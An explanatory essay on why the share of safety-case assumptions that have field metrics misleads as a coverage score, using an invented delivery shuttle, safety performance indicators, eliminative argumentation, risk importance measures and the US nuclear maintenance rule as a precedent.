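# Why the percentage of monitored assumptions misleads as a coverage score

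## What the percentage of monitored assumptions counts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of hazardous systems write one to show a regulator, customer or independent assessor why the system may operate, and to check their own reasoning as they build it. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the practice to the British chemical industry, where rules on major accident hazards required companies in 1989 to write such a report on a site's risks. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power also write safety cases. The method spread among driverless vehicle companies after 2020, when UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, first appeared.

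The safety case is particularly important for these companies. When Axios published *How safe is safe enough?* (2025), the United States had no federal rules on vehicle autonomy, so each company decided for itself when its vehicle was safe enough. Aurora, which builds driverless trucks, promised not to launch them until its safety case was "fully closed", meaning roughly that every claim in it had enough support.

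A safety case also rests on assumptions, and an assumption that holds at approval may fail a year later. Operators therefore monitor some of their assumptions with field metrics. The obvious way to summarize this monitoring is the percentage of assumptions that have a metric. That percentage is an accurate count, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of the danger being monitored.

### From one claim to many leaves

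Aurora has published the top four levels of its argument, in a version dated January 2023. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Wagner and Carlan list the five claims that support it: the vehicle drives proficiently in normal operation, it fails safely, it copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes, and the enterprise is trustworthy.

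Nobody can test a claim like that last one directly, so engineers split it into narrower claims until a test report or an audit bears directly on each one. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* separates this evidence into product evidence, such as specifications and test results, and process evidence, which shows that staff produced those results systematically and with independent review. A passing test is weak support if the laboratory skipped its own procedures.

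The result is a tree, which many engineers draw in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language with separate symbols for claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Evidence directly supports only the lowest claims in the tree. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each higher claim as depending on the claims beneath it and on a stated strategy for combining them. A leaf is a lowest-level claim or assumption that either has direct evidence or is taken as given.

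Suppose a company wants to run a driverless delivery shuttle in one district of a town. Part of its argument is that the shuttle will not strike pedestrians, which rests on two narrower claims: the shuttle detects a pedestrian early enough, and it can then stop in the distance it has. The company has evidence for the detection claim, a test report from running the shuttle past several thousand pedestrians on a closed course and in supervised street trials. But the report covers only the pedestrians in those trials. To reach a conclusion about the pedestrians of next winter, the company needs a further leaf, which is an assumption: pedestrian detection in the field matches testing. No document from before launch can establish this, though it is reasonable to assume the two populations are similar until something changes.

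### How a leaf becomes false

Arguments of this kind are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. Wagner and Carlan use two terms from logic to explain how such an argument decays. It is valid if its premises, assuming they are true, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If a town opens a school on the route of the invented shuttle, the safety case may lose its soundness even though its reasoning is as good as before and nobody at the company has made a mistake.

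Ratiu and colleagues trace the gaps in safety cases to three causes: weak evidence under a leaf, a claim that engineers split incompletely into subclaims, and a design assumption that later stops being true. With weak evidence, the leaf may have been false from the start, and field data only reveal it. An incomplete split is harder to deal with because the leaf that matters is missing from the tree, so no one can attach a metric to it.

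Software that learns from data adds further ways for a leaf to become out of date. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but developers of AI systems keep retraining them, refreshing their data and giving them new tools, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. An application may also depend on another company's language model, which that company can change without notice, so that the application no longer matches the configuration in the safety case. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions that would follow from it. Their review covers only literature published up to August 2025, so it is poor evidence of what companies do in-house, but it suggests that anyone who wants to monitor a safety case will find few worked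 examples.

### Safety performance indicators

A claim is usually monitored with a safety performance indicator (SPI), a metric tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold whose violation counts against that claim. UL 4600 at first described SPIs loosely, as performance metrics related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) proposed a tighter wording, in which an SPI is a metric that draws its values from evidence and uses a "threshold comparison" to "condition a claim" in the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues quote that wording as the standard's own definition.

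Each part of the definition excludes some metrics. The values must come from measurement, so a calculated failure rate does not qualify. There must be a threshold, because a number alone does not show whether performance is good enough. Koopman and Kane observe that if a camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, nobody can call that good or bad without knowing what the other sensors catch and where the vehicle drives. The comparison must also bear on a claim in the safety case. Smoothness in corners matters to passengers, and a company may well measure it, but it is an ordinary key performance indicator unless such a claim depends on it.

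One leaf for the invented shuttle is the claim that a remote operator responds fast enough when the vehicle sends a help request. The metric could be the share of requests that an operator answers within ten seconds over a rolling week, with a threshold of 99%. A week at 97% would then be an SPI violation. The company would have to treat its claim about response time as false and find out why, even if no one was hurt that week.

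Violations do not always require action on a single vehicle. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that budgets for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may fall within that budget, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether it is part of a trend. An SPI therefore differs from an on-board monitor that stops the vehicle.

Koopman and Kane treat a violated SPI as proof that the claim is false. A satisfied SPI is much weaker evidence that the claim is true because, as Ratiu and colleagues stress, a claim can fail while its indicator stays within bounds. For example, the shuttle's log might record when an operator accepts a request, although safety depends on when she understands the scene. Response times would then look excellent in a week when operators were too tired to help.

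SPIs are either lagging or leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm or near-harm that has already happened, such as deaths, other crashes, breaches of traffic rules and near hits. In Wagner and Carlan's scheme, they belong to claims high in the tree. Confidence in them grows only as the fleet covers more distance, so a small operator learns little from three months without incidents. Leading indicators belong deeper in the tree and measure faults that tend to come before harm, such as sensor malfunctions, perception failures or software components that do not run correctly. Under UL 4600, a developer may not rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging indicators later recorded, because otherwise nobody knows whether the leading indicators predict anything.

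### Count coverage

Count coverage is the number of leaves with at least one metric, divided by the number of leaves. With *m* for the leaves that have a metric and *n* for all leaves:

count coverage = *m* / *n*

A leaf counts once whether it has one metric or five. A metric that monitors three leaves raises *m* by three. A fleet-wide crash counter attaches to the top-level claim, so it adds nothing to the score, even though it may be the only metric that reveals a hazard no one wrote a leaf for.

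The ratio has merits. It takes little work to compute, because a company that ties each SPI to a claim already holds both lists and only has to compare them. Anyone with the lists can recompute it, and an assessor who distrusts the company's estimates of risk can still agree with its arithmetic. The leaves that do not count toward *m* form a list of unmonitored assumptions, which is probably the most useful product of the exercise and worth having even if the company never shares the percentage. The score also rises each time an engineer attaches a metric to a new leaf, so managers can follow the work from month to month, and a single number fits on a dashboard where an argument tree would not.

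There is also a practical reason to want a summary. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a safety case for an automated vehicle is so large that engineers can feasibly attach SPIs to only some of its claims, so people will ask how many claims have them.

However, there is no known documented case of an organisation, tool or standard reporting count coverage for a safety case. It should not be presented as a requirement of UL 4600 either. The standard requires developers to build SPIs into the safety case, collect violations and improve the product in response, but none of the SPI clauses that Ratiu and colleagues discuss sets a percentage of claims to monitor. Their own criteria for sufficient coverage are qualitative. Lagging indicators should catch every incident, loss and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle, leading indicators should give enough warning to act, and all important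 aspects of the safety case should have indicators. They also note the objection that no set of SPIs may be sufficient in an open and changing environment.

The closest published measure to count coverage is the Autonomy Readiness Measure of Kodiak AI, another developer of driverless trucks. It is the percentage of claims and evidence in a safety case that are "materially complete", not the percentage of assumptions that are monitored. Kodiak AI's *Best of 2025* put the figure for long-haul driving at 78% in November 2025. Kodiak AI (2026) then reported 84% for February, 86% through April, 91% for July and 93% for the end of August, and used the latest figure to reassure investors that a launch by the end of the year remained on track. Lampinen (2025) reported in *Aurora autonomous truck* that Aurora had tracked its own progress before launch with a measure of the same name.

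Kodiak's series is easy to follow, even for a reader who has never seen a safety case, because it is one number that goes up. But the number depends on who decides what counts, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking describes it as the share that Kodiak itself considers complete. It also measures completion, which means having evidence before launch, whereas monitoring means finding out after launch that the evidence no longer applies. Kodiak scores its industrial safety case at 100%, and 35 trucks were running under it without anyone in the cab at the end of June 2026. That score doesn't show how many of the claims the company checks in service. Kodiak's director of safety mentions continual validation of the assumptions behind the argument, but the company gives no number for it.

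### Two ways to monitor an invented shuttle

The table lists all ten leaves of the invented delivery shuttle's safety case. A real safety case would have far more, but ten are enough to show how the ratio behaves. Each leaf has a risk share, which is the fraction of the total expected harm from unnoticed failed assumptions that the leaf accounts for. A real operator would have to estimate these shares, but here they are invented too.

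| Leaf (invented example) | Risk share | How it could become false | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Pedestrian detection in the field matches testing | 40% | Winter clothing or low sun that the trials did not include | no metric | metric |
| L2 Operating area stays as characterised | 25% | A new school, a diverted road | no metric | metric |
| L3 Braking performs as specified | 10% | Worn pads, a faulty actuator | metric | no metric |
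| L4 Remote operator responds in time | 8% | Too few staff on the night shift | metric | no metric |
| L5 Map updates arrive and are correct | 5% | A supplier misses a delivery | metric | no metric |
| L6 Software version matches the tested one | 4% | A partial update across the fleet | metric | no metric |
| L7 Sensor cleaning works | 3% | A blocked nozzle | metric | no metric |
| L8 Tyre wear stays within limits | 2% | A longer route than planned | metric | no metric |
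| L9 Staff training is current | 2% | A lapsed certificate | metric | no metric |
| L10 Logs are complete and intact | 1% | A full disk | metric | no metric |
| **Count coverage** | | | **80%** | **20%** |

Suppose the company can use only one of two monitoring sets. Set A has a metric for each of the eight leaves from L3 to L10, so its count coverage is 8/10, or 80%. Set B has metrics for only L1 and L2, so its count coverage is 2/10, or 20%.

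Many engineering teams would build Set A first because most of the eight metrics need little more than a query and a threshold. The vehicle already reports its brake pressure and software version, the control room already records the time of each call, and the training records are in a personnel database. Metrics for L1 and L2 take much more work. A shuttle that overlooks a pedestrian does not log the error, so the company needs another source of data, perhaps staff who review recorded footage and mark the people the software missed. To learn whether the district has changed, someone has to survey it again and compare the result with the description in the safety case.

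Set A scores four times as high as set B, so an operator who reports only count coverage has every reason to prefer it. Whether set A also protects the public better depends on two quantities that count coverage leaves out: how much harm each leaf would cause if it failed unnoticed, and how likely its metric is to cross the threshold in time for someone to act.

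## Choosing what to count, and how splitting the argument changes the answer

Sets A and B are two ways of monitoring the invented shuttle, and their scores of 80% and 20% depend on which parts of the safety case someone chose to include in the list of ten, what they required of a metric before counting it, and how finely they divided the argument. A reasonable engineer could decide each of these differently and get another percentage for the same vehicle.

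### Which parts of the argument belong in the denominator

An argument tree holds more than claims and evidence. In its summary of Goal Structuring Notation, *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) also lists ovals for stated assumptions, rounded rectangles for context, and a small diamond that marks a claim as needing further development.

An assumption without evidence needs a monitor more than most leaves do, but counting only the claims that have evidence would leave it out. That count may be convenient because the company already keeps a record of its evidence. For the invented shuttle, it would remove the assumption L1 and raise set A from 8/10 to 8/9, or 89%.

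Context is harder to classify. A context node usually holds a definition, such as a description of the streets where the shuttle runs. A definition can't be false, but the claims attached to it are about the streets as described, so they may stop applying when the town changes the streets. One engineer might write L2 (the operating area stays as characterised) as a claim, while another might attach the district survey as context. If the denominator then leaves out both context and assumptions, L1 and L2 disappear and set A scores 8/8. A sensible rule is to count a context node whenever events in the field could make it out of date.

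Undeveloped claims are not strictly leaves, because they have no evidence yet and nobody has agreed to take them as given. Leaving them out inflates the score most when the argument is least finished. If the invented safety case had two undeveloped claims besides its ten leaves, counting them would lower set A's score to 8/12, or 67%. That is probably still too high, since each claim may become several leaves once someone develops it.

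It is better to list indicators on claims higher in the tree, such as a fleet-wide crash counter, separately than to count those claims in the percentage. Counting them would give some credit for the crash counter. If the ten leaves sat under three intermediate claims and one top claim, and the counter monitored the top one, Set A plus the counter would score 9/14, or 64%. But the intermediate claims only summarise the leaves beneath them, so an engineer who added another layer of summaries would lower the score without assuming anything new.

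### What a metric needs before it counts

The loosest rule for the numerator counts every leaf with a planned metric. A stricter rule counts only leaves whose metric is live, meaning it currently returns data. An even stricter rule also requires a threshold and an owner who must act on a violation. Suppose the company has planned all eight metrics in set A, six are live, and four of those six also have a threshold and an owner. Its count coverage is 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on the rule.

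A planned metric can't detect anything yet, and a live metric without a threshold is not an SPI under Koopman and Kane's definition, since no value of it would count against the claim. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also requires an indicator to state its exposure, the amount of operation over which the threshold applies. For example, three late answers from the shuttle's remote operators might be acceptable over a month but alarming if they all came in one morning.

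Monitoring protects people only if each assumption has an owner who learns of violations and has the authority to act on them. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, argue that monitoring works only if a responsible organisation collects the information. For a road vehicle, they note that fleet owners, independent service centres, manufacturers and private owners may hold some of it. For the shuttle, the operator would have the call log, the manufacturer the software versions and the town the list of planned roadworks.

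The strictest rule is best for a headline figure, with planned metrics listed separately. "Live" should also mean that data arrived recently, because a broken feed shows no violations. Even then, the numerator can rise without any new measurement if the company assigns one metric to several leaves.

### Splitting and merging leaves

Engineers have a lot of discretion over granularity, which is how finely they split the argument into leaves. L3, the claim that braking performs as specified, could just as well be five leaves, one each for the pads, the discs, the fluid, the actuators and the control software.

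Suppose *m* of *n* leaves have a metric. Splitting one leaf into *k* parts removes one leaf and adds *k*, so the denominator becomes *n* + *k* − 1. If the original leaf had a metric and every part has one too, the numerator grows by the same amount:

count coverage after splitting a monitored leaf = (*m* + *k* − 1) / (*n* + *k* − 1)

If the original leaf had no metric and neither do its parts, only the denominator grows:

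count coverage after splitting an unmonitored leaf = *m* / (*n* + *k* − 1)

The first expression is larger than *m*/*n* whenever at least one leaf is unmonitored, and it approaches 100% as *k* grows, while the second falls towards zero. Merging leaves has the opposite effect. For example, merging two unmonitored leaves raises the percentage to *m*/(*n* − 1).

| Change to the invented argument, under set A | Leaves with a metric | All leaves | Count coverage |
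|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Split L3 (braking) into five, each with a metric | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Split L1 (pedestrian detection) into five | 8 | 14 | 57% |
| Merge L1 with L2 (operating area) | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Merge L2 with L5 (map updates) | 8 | 9 | 89% |

Every row describes the same shuttle, and in every row the company would not notice if the shuttle started failing to detect pedestrians.

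Splitting L3 raises set A's score only if all five parts have a metric. If the company can monitor only four of them, the score is 11/14, or 79%, slightly lower than before the split. In general, splitting a monitored leaf into *k* parts, of which *m* are monitored, raises the score only if (*m* − 1)/(*k* − 1) is higher than the score before the split.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. An engineer could reasonably merge L2 with L5 into one leaf, "the map and the operating area are up to date". The company already checks that map updates arrive, so the new leaf has a metric and L2 drops off the list of unmonitored assumptions. If the engineer then merges L1 with L3 into "the shuttle detects pedestrians and brakes for them", set A reaches 8/8 without any new metrics.

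Splitting a leaf can even reverse the order of the two sets. If the company splits L1 into eight leaves, one for each combination of light and weather, set A scores 8/17, or 47%. Set B, with a metric for each of the eight, scores 9/17, or 53%. A score that weights leaves by risk share responds differently, because the new leaves divide L1's original share between them.

One split hardly changes the score of a large safety case. With 800 of 1,000 leaves monitored, splitting a monitored leaf into five moves the score from 80% to 80.1%. But splitting leaves consistently changes the score at any size. If a team writes every monitored leaf as *k* leaves, the score becomes *km*/(*km* + *n* − *m*). For set A with *k* = 2, that is 16/18, or 89%. A team that instead splits every unmonitored leaf in two gets 8/12, or 67%. Both figures would be the same for a tree a hundred times larger with the same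 share of leaves monitored, so two companies could run identical vehicles with identical monitoring and report 89% and 67%.

Two organisations' percentages therefore can't be compared unless they use the same tree. The same caution applies to the readiness measures of Kodiak AI and Aurora, because each company divides up its own argument.

A company's score can drift upwards without anyone intending it. Engineers tend to split a claim when they have detailed data about it, and those data make it easy to attach metrics to the parts. Claims without data stay coarse because nobody is working on them. Conversely, if a team studies pedestrian detection and replaces L1 with five precise assumptions before it has metrics for them, the score falls from 80% to 57%, even though the team has done useful work.

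Someone could also inflate the score deliberately in the same way. A manager with a target of 85% could reach it by asking for L3 to be split, and an assessor would find all the new leaves sensible. Calculating the old and new scores on the same version of the tree shows whether monitoring has improved or the argument has only been rearranged.

### The count of eliminated defeaters

Researchers studying confidence in safety cases ran into the same difficulty with a different count. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method now known as eliminative argumentation. Engineers list a claim's defeaters and try to show that each one is false. Defeaters are reasons why the claim, its evidence or the inference between them might be wrong. If the engineers eliminate *i* of *n* defeaters, their confidence in the claim is "*i*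 out of *n*". This is called Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon.

In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues apply the method to a tiny program. The claim is that the program contains no errors that appear every time the faulty code runs. The program has four basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one entrance and one exit, and a single successful test runs three of them. With one defeater for each block, the test eliminates three out of four. An engineer could instead use one defeater for each of the program's two possible paths, and the same test would then eliminate one out of two. In both versions the remaining doubt is about a block that has never run, and they warn against treating the argument with the higher count as the better one.

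They write that two out of four can't be reduced to 1/2 or converted to 0.5, because either would hide that two doubts remain. The following year, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein replaced the slash with a vertical bar in *Eliminative Induction* and stated that the expression "is not a fraction".

That second paper also has a rule for the denominator, which is to count only the defeaters at or nearest the leaves. Its example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The diagram shows eight defeaters, but the engineers have since refined two general ones into more specific doubts, so only six count. Evidence or argument has eliminated four. The other two are that the people in the trials were not typical users and that the conditions of use were not typical. Both closely resemble L1 in the invented shuttle. Goodenough and colleagues call the denominator "not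 so interesting" and tell the reader to look at the doubts that remain.

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, thinks the count has a deeper problem. He traces the count to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who meant it as a rank. Cohen ordered the tests of a hypothesis from most to least likely to falsify it, and made each test include the ones before it. "Three out of five" meant that the hypothesis had passed the third test in that order, and the figure could be compared only with those of other hypotheses facing the same tests. Eliminative argumentation uses the same kind of figure without ordering the tests.

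Unless defeaters are ranked, they all count equally. Graydon compares two defeaters of a claim that rests on software tests: that someone tested the wrong version, and that a random memory error corrupted the report while the author was typing it. Each adds one to the count, though only the first deserves much worry. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that the numbers should reflect likelihood or importance. They also assumed that developers would not choose defeaters to mislead, but Graydon points out that two honest analysts can divide the same doubt into different numbers of defeaters. He allows that the count might still be useful, but as of 2016 he knew of no published study showing that its value outweighed the errors it could cause.

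*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses a stricter rule, so there is no count to interpret. If even one defeater is unresolved, the node it attacks is unsupported and the whole safety case stays open.

Count coverage ignores how important each assumption is and depends on how the analyst divides the argument. It also turns the count into a percentage, which Goodenough and colleagues told their readers not to do. "Eight of ten leaves, with L1 and L2 unmonitored" is only a few words longer than "80%", and it shows readers where to look.

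### Counting the ways an assumption could fail

Defeaters can also supply a better list of things to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy go through the elements of the finished safety case, including claims, evidence and context, and ask what foreseeable event in operation could defeat each one. They write each answer as a challenge claim, which would become true if certain counter-evidence appeared in service. For each item of counter-evidence, they then define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger at which the counter-evidence counts as present.

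Their worked example is the part of an autonomous vehicle's safety case that concerns object detection. The claim is that the object detection component meets a particular safety requirement. It rests on test results and on the quality of the design and development. The test results, in turn, matter only if the test cases suit the operating context and if the test platform resembles the real vehicle. One challenge to this last point is that someone may modify the vehicle after launch. The counter-evidence would be a change report, so the operator has to monitor changes to the vehicle. The paper lists nine items of counter-evidence, of which these are five:

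| What could undermine the argument | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection is worse than in testing | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test rate by 10% |
| Conditions differ from those expected | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images fall outside the test distribution |
| Someone modifies the vehicle | Physical changes, such as new sensors | Changes that may affect the software | Notice of a modification |
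| Someone updates the detection software | Software version | Any change | A non-approved version is running |
| The camera loses calibration | Calibration records | Time since last calibration | More than six months |

The argument determines the threshold, as in the case of the 10% trigger. In testing, the component did comfortably better than required, so Hawkins and Ryan Conmy can ignore small deviations. At 10% above the test rate, the vehicle still meets the requirement, but the test results no longer describe it well, and the operator has time to investigate. The investigation may find that other sensors compensate for the shortfall, or that the trigger was badly chosen. If the challenge stands, the operator may have to lower the vehicle's speed, keep it out of some environments or, in the extreme, ground the fleet.

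Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's list would make a better denominator than the leaves, though they do not turn it into a percentage. Each item is an event that someone could observe, and an engineer who merged L2 with L5 would still have to list the new school and the diverted road. The table for the invented shuttle lists thirteen such events across its ten leaves. If the brake metric would reveal worn pads as well as a faulty actuator, set A monitors nine of the thirteen, or 69%.

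The new denominator still depends on who writes the list. Splitting "low sun" into sunrise and sunset would lower set A's score to 9/14, or 64%, and an event nobody foresaw is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate the method on their own simplified example and leave trials by independent engineers to later work, so it is hard to say how complete such lists are in practice. Their first monitor also has the same difficulty as a metric for L1, since it needs a count of missed pedestrians.

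### A completeness condition instead of a score

Denney and Pai replace the percentage with a condition that a safety case either meets or fails. They work on aviation safety cases, with autonomous taxiing as their example, and derive the safety argument from a model of how accidents happen. The model links initiating events to a hazard and then to an accident, with barriers meant to stop the sequence. Working backwards through this chain, they argue that each accident is sufficiently unlikely because its causes are as rare as assumed and the barriers against it work. They attach indicators to these claims about event probabilities and barrier effectiveness. An engineer may add or replace indicators, for example when something new in the environment becomes observable, but the argument then has to change to stay consistent with them.

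To state the condition, Denney and Pai define two mappings. *F* takes an argument and extracts the indicators that belong to it. *G* takes a set of indicators and builds a skeleton argument around them. They then require:

*F*;*G* ≤ *I* and *G*;*F* = *I*

The semicolon means "followed by", and *I* is the mapping that changes nothing. Under the first condition, if you extract the indicators from an argument and build a skeleton from them, the original argument contains that skeleton, possibly with more reasoning around it. Every indicator therefore has its rationale somewhere in the argument. Under the second, if you build a skeleton from the indicators and extract them again, you get the same set. Denney and Pai take this to ensure that all quantifiable parts of the argument appear among the indicators. They offer it as an outline, with a preliminary implementation of the indicators in their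 software.

The invented shuttle fails this condition with set A, because L1 rests on a test report with a measured detection rate and no indicator tracks that rate in service. Splitting the braking claim into five would not help. Set B also fails, because it has no indicator for the remote operator's response time, so the company can't use the condition to choose between the sets.

The answer also depends on which assumptions count as quantifiable. A detection rate is already a number, but L2, "the operating area stays as characterised", is not. The company could therefore meet the condition without monitoring L2 until someone defined a measure for it, such as the number of road changes since the last survey.

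## Finding the assumptions that carry most of the risk

To choose between its two monitoring sets, the shuttle company has to estimate how much harm each leaf would cause if it failed undetected. The table for this invented example already lists those estimates, including 40% for L1 and 25% for L2, but doesn't show how they were calculated.

### Giving each leaf a risk share

A leaf's risk share combines two estimates. One is the probability *p* that the leaf becomes false during some period, such as a month. The other is the harm *h* that follows if it does and nobody notices. Their product is the expected harm from that leaf, and dividing by the total for all *n* leaves gives the share:

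risk share of leaf *i* = *pᵢhᵢ* / (*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *pₙhₙ*)

These numbers would produce the invented shuttle's shares. Harm is the number of serious injuries expected before someone discovers the failure by chance.

| Leaf (invented example) | Chance of becoming false in a month | Serious injuries if nobody notices | Chance × harm | Risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Pedestrian detection | 2% | 0.2 | 0.0040 | 40% |
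| L2 Operating area | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 25% |
| L3 Braking | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 10% |
| L4 Remote operator | 2% | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 8% |
| L5 Map updates | 2.5% | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| L6 Software version | 1% | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 4% |
| L7 Sensor cleaning | 3% | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 3% |
| L8 Tyre wear | 2% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2% |
| L9 Staff training | 4% | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 2% |
| L10 Logs | 2% | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 1% |
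| **Total** | | | **0.0100** | **100%** |

Ranking the leaves by severity alone would put braking first, and ranking them by likelihood alone would put the operating area first, but pedestrian detection has the largest product of severity and likelihood. L1 and L2, which are unmonitored in Set A, together account for 65% of the risk.

The condition "if nobody notices" is easy to forget. A company that estimates harm from its own incident history will get a low figure for worn brake pads, because its mechanics find them before they do most of the harm they could. If the company then used that figure to decide what to monitor, it might stop checking the brakes.

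Some of these probabilities are easier to estimate than others. A supplier can give failure rates for brake actuators, and the town's records would show how often roads in the district change. Nobody has a record of how often pedestrians stop resembling the ones in the trials, so the 2% for L1 would be a judgement. At 1% instead of 2%, L1's share drops to 25% and L2's rises to 31%, which reverses their order, but the two still make up more than half of the total. L1 would fall level with braking only if the estimate were four times too high. The ranking is therefore less sensitive to errors in the estimates than the percentages are, which matters because critics of numerical weights object mainly to their false precision.

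### When shares can be added

The formula adds up the products, which is correct only if the harm from several false assumptions is the sum of the harm from each. The failures don't need to be independent, because expected values add even when failures tend to occur together. But the sum underestimates the risk when two failures together do much more harm than they would separately. For example, a blocked sensor nozzle and low winter sun may each be tolerable but together hide a pedestrian completely.

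If the ten invented leaves fail independently, two or more become false in the same month only about 2% of the time. This limits the error, because the combinations would need to be very harmful to change the shares much. Overlaps are more common than that for two reasons. A leaf stays false until somebody notices, so one that fails in March may still be false when another fails in June. Several leaves can also fail from one cause. For example, a staff shortage on the night shift could slow the remote operators (L4) and let their training lapse (L9).

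The simple sum fails worst for backups. Imagine two safeguards that each have a 1% chance of failing in a month, where one failure alone does no harm but both together cause a serious injury. An analyst who assesses each leaf as if everything else works gives both a risk share of zero. If the failures are independent, the expected harm is 0.0001 injuries a month. If half of the failures come from a cause that disables both safeguards, it is about 0.005, or fifty times higher.

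Engineers who build fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component failures, avoid this by analyzing each combination as a unit. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the accident, where every failure in the set is needed. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, multiply the probabilities within each cut set and then add the results, which slightly overestimates the accident's probability. They assume that the failures are independent and enter any shared cause in the tree as its own event. A safety case can do something similar by listing "L4 and L9 both false" on a separate line with its own share of the risk.

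### Why the structure of the argument matters

A leaf's position in the argument can matter more than its chance of being false. Suppose the shuttle company supports the claim that the vehicle avoids pedestrians with two lines of argument, either of which would be enough. One line rests on street trials and the other on a simulation by a separate team. Each has a probability of 0.1 of being wrong, independently of the other, so both are wrong with a probability of only 0.01. If the company discovers a flaw in the trials, the probability that the claim is wrong rises to 0.1, since the simulation still supports it. (This cautiously treats a claim without support as wrong.)

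Now suppose both lines use the same survey of the district. If the survey is inaccurate, both lines fail and the claim is wrong for certain. Count coverage gives the survey the same weight as the trials.

Probabilistic risk assessment, the practice of combining failure probabilities into an overall probability of an accident, has standard ways to measure this difference. Let *P* be the probability that the top claim is wrong, *P*(*i* false) that probability once leaf *i* is known to be false, and *P*(*i* true) the probability once it is known to be true. Then:

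- Birnbaum importance = *P*(*i* false) − *P*(*i* true)
- Fussell-Vesely importance = (*P* − *P*(*i* true)) / *P*, in its common approximate form
- risk achievement worth = *P*(*i* false) / *P*
- risk reduction worth = *P* / *P*(*i* true)

Give the survey a probability of 0.01 of being inaccurate. The claim is then wrong if the survey is inaccurate or if both lines fail for their own reasons, so *P* = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. The measures come out as follows:

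| Leaf (invented example) | Chance of being false | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street trials are sound | 0.1 | 0.099 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Simulation is sound | 0.1 | 0.099 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Shared survey is accurate | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50% | 50 |

Fussell-Vesely importance is the same for all three leaves. It measures how much of the current risk would disappear if the leaf were certain to hold, and the survey's low chance of error cancels out its greater effect. Risk achievement worth measures how much higher the risk would be if the leaf had failed, regardless of how likely that failure is. By this measure, the survey is about nine times as important as either line. A company deciding what to monitor needs both measures, because a monitor is meant to detect failures that would do serious harm, but the company can't afford to monitor every remote possibility.

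A risk share is closest to Fussell-Vesely importance, which multiplies the leaf's chance of being false by its Birnbaum importance, which takes the place of harm, and divides the result by *P*. But the three Fussell-Vesely values add up to 149%, because the risk that the trials and the simulation both fail is counted under each. To get shares that add up to 100%, the company can split the risk of each combination equally among its members, which here gives about 25%, 25% and 50%.

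### How American nuclear plants decide what to monitor

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for choosing what to monitor by its importance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) maintenance rule, published in 1991 and in effect since July 1996, requires licence holders to monitor the performance or condition of their equipment against goals "commensurate with safety", unless they can show that preventive maintenance already keeps it working. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a draft guide to the rule, reproduces its text.

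Plants can comply by following the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), which engineers know by its number, NUMARC 93-01. A plant first decides which systems are "risk significant". If it uses its probabilistic risk assessment for this, it applies three tests, all of which concern core damage frequency, the estimated rate of accidents that damage the reactor core:

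| Measure | A system is probably risk significant if |
|---|---|
| Risk reduction worth | it exceeds 1.005, or the system is among those that make up about 99% of the total for maintenance-related failures |
| Contribution to core damage | it appears in the top-ranked cut sets that together make up about 90% of core damage frequency |
| Risk achievement worth | core damage frequency would at least double if the system failed |

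These tests are inclusive. A leaf with a 1% risk share has a risk reduction worth of 1/0.99, or 1.01, so all ten leaves of the invented shuttle would pass the 1.005 threshold. The 99% rule would drop only the logs (L10), and the first five or six leaves would cover roughly 90% of the risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns plants that each measure picks out a different set of systems because each defines importance differently, and advises them to use all three.

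A panel of people who know the plant's risk model, operations and maintenance reviews the results and draws up the final list, because no threshold is enough by itself. Part of the panel's job is to make up for weaknesses in the model, such as cut sets that analysts left out because they looked too improbable. The NRC visited nine sites that were trying out the rule early on and judged such panels an appropriate and practical method.

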